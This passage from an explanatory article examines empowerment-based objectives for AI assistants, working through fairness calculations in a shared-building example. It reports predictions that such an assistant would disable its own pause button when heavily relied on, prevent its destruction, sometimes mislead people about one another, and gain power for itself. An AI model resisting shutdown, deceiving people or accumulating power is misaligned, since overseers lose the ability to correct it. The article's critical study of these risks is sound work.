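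- It can open a large wing for the user, but this blocks the neighbour's only door.
- It can open half of the wing for the user and one extra room for the neighbour.
- It can clear a shared corridor, which gives both of them the same rooms.

If each room is a possible goal and we ignore discounting, a person's individual power is the logarithm of the number of rooms they can reach. Their potential empowerment is the same, so the results differ only because each rule combines the two people's scores differently. With ξ = 1, the fair total is −log₂(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rooms the two people can reach.

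| Job | User's rooms | Neighbour's rooms | User's power alone (bits) | Sum (bits) | Fair total P (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Open the whole wing | 32 | 1 | **5** | 5 | −0.04 |
| Open half the wing | 16 | 3 | 4 | **5.58** | 1.34 |
| Clear the corridor | 6 | 6 | 2.58 | 5.17 | **1.58** |

Each rule leads to a different job. An assistant that considers only the user opens the whole wing, one that adds up both people's power opens half of it, and the fair assistant clears the corridor. The fair assistant would rather do nothing than open the whole wing, even if the wing had a million rooms. But it doesn't require equality. If the corridor led to only five rooms each, the total for clearing it would be 1.32 bits, and the assistant would open half the wing instead.

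More generally, if everyone starts with 1 bit of power, no increase in the power of up to 2^ξ − 1 other people can make up for one person's fall to zero. That limit is one other person when ξ = 1 and seven when ξ = 3. The researchers concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that every individual has some minimal rights.

The fourth layer applies the same reasoning to time. Suppose everyone's present power is 0 bits now and 4 bits later, or 2 bits at both times. Both futures sum to 4 bits. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, the uneven future has a long-term power of −log₂(1 + 1/16), or −0.09 bits, and the steady one has −log₂(1/4 + 1/4), or 1 bit. The assistant therefore avoids plans that leave people powerless for a while in return for more power later. A larger ρ also makes it more averse to uncertainty about which future will happen.

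### What the fair assistant would do

The 2026 paper works out what its objective would favour in simple situations, without training an assistant. Some of the results differ clearly from what mutual information would favour.

An assistant that maximises potential empowerment has no reason to stop adding options, but a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when there are more to choose from. The fair assistant offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. The researchers describe this as avoiding overwhelming people, but a person with 19 options would pick the one they want only 53% of the time. With ζ = 2, the figure stays close to half however large β is, so the number of options might still overwhelm many people.

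The fair assistant also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command or answer 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the assistant obeys immediately, the person's capability is 0.891. If it asks once, their capability rises to 0.964. Asking a second time lowers it slightly to 0.958, because of the delay and the extra chances of a mistake, so the assistant asks only once.

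The AI also has a reason to make binding promises, such as labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels say, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham strengthened this incentive by having the AI assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption for its effect on the AI rather than for its realism.

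The paper's analysis of an off switch is less reassuring. It considers a robot that can enable or disable its own pause button and whose help is worth d bits of power to a person. The robot leaves the button enabled approximately when γ_r × p × d < 1, where p is the fraction of the time the person would have it paused. With d = 10 and γ_r = 0.99, it would leave the button enabled only if the person would have it paused less than about a tenth of the time.

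However, the proof raises the number of bits to a power, where the paper's own formula for L raises 2 to the number of bits. Correcting this, with ξ = η = ρ = 1, changes the condition to

γ_r × p × (2^d − 1) < 1

A robot whose help is worth 10 bits would then disable the button if the person paused it more than about once in 1,000 steps. If its help were worth only 1 bit, the person could pause it as often as they liked. The objective therefore makes a robot harder to pause the more people depend on it. The paper also predicts that the robot will usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently.

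Other predictions rest on informal arguments. The researchers expect the robot to follow social norms, divide resources fairly evenly and hesitate to give people the means to harm others. They also expect it to mislead people about one another in some situations. For example, if people would cooperate only when they wrongly believed that everyone else would, the robot could increase their power by encouraging that belief.

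### Whose influence, and in which direction

The fair objective includes everyone on its list of people, but someone has to choose whom to list. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a single person, and Myers and colleagues note that this setup can also be read as maximising the empowerment of everyone other than the assistant. But treating a group as one agent doesn't protect its members. In the shared building, opening the whole wing gives the pair 5 bits of influence, all of which belongs to the user. Someone could also easily aim the method at one chosen person. Because societies have distributed power so unequally, the researchers urge practitioners to take care over whom they empower, but they don't propose a rule for deciding.

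The ESR researchers also warn that changing a single sign in the reward would produce an "assistant" that minimises a person's influence, which someone could use to handicap political opponents. Game designers have already used the reversed objective to create enemies for a player. The researchers offer no technical safeguard against this misuse, and the algorithm probably could not contain one, since it has no way to distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

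An assistant could also learn to increase its own influence, and Ellis and colleagues warned that this could produce a power-seeking agent. ESR compares predictions made with and without the person's action, so leaving out the assistant's action instead would reward the assistant for empowering itself. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* argues that its own methods do not pose this risk because they focus on collaboration between people and AI. This is a reasonable defence of Empower, which never rewards the model for influence, but it doesn't address deliberate changes to the objective.

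It also doesn't cover an assistant that gains power as a means of helping, which Turner and colleagues' work on power-seeking suggests many kinds of agent would do. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this could happen under the fair objective. For example, a robot that does research and shares everything it finds may be the only one able to understand some of the results, so its own power could grow faster than anyone else's. Nothing in L limits the robot's power, and the researchers consider it debatable whether such growth is a problem as long as people's power also increases. To guard against dependence, they suggest having the robot plan as if there were always a small chance that it will break down or start working against people. This would give it a reason to make sure that people can manage without it.
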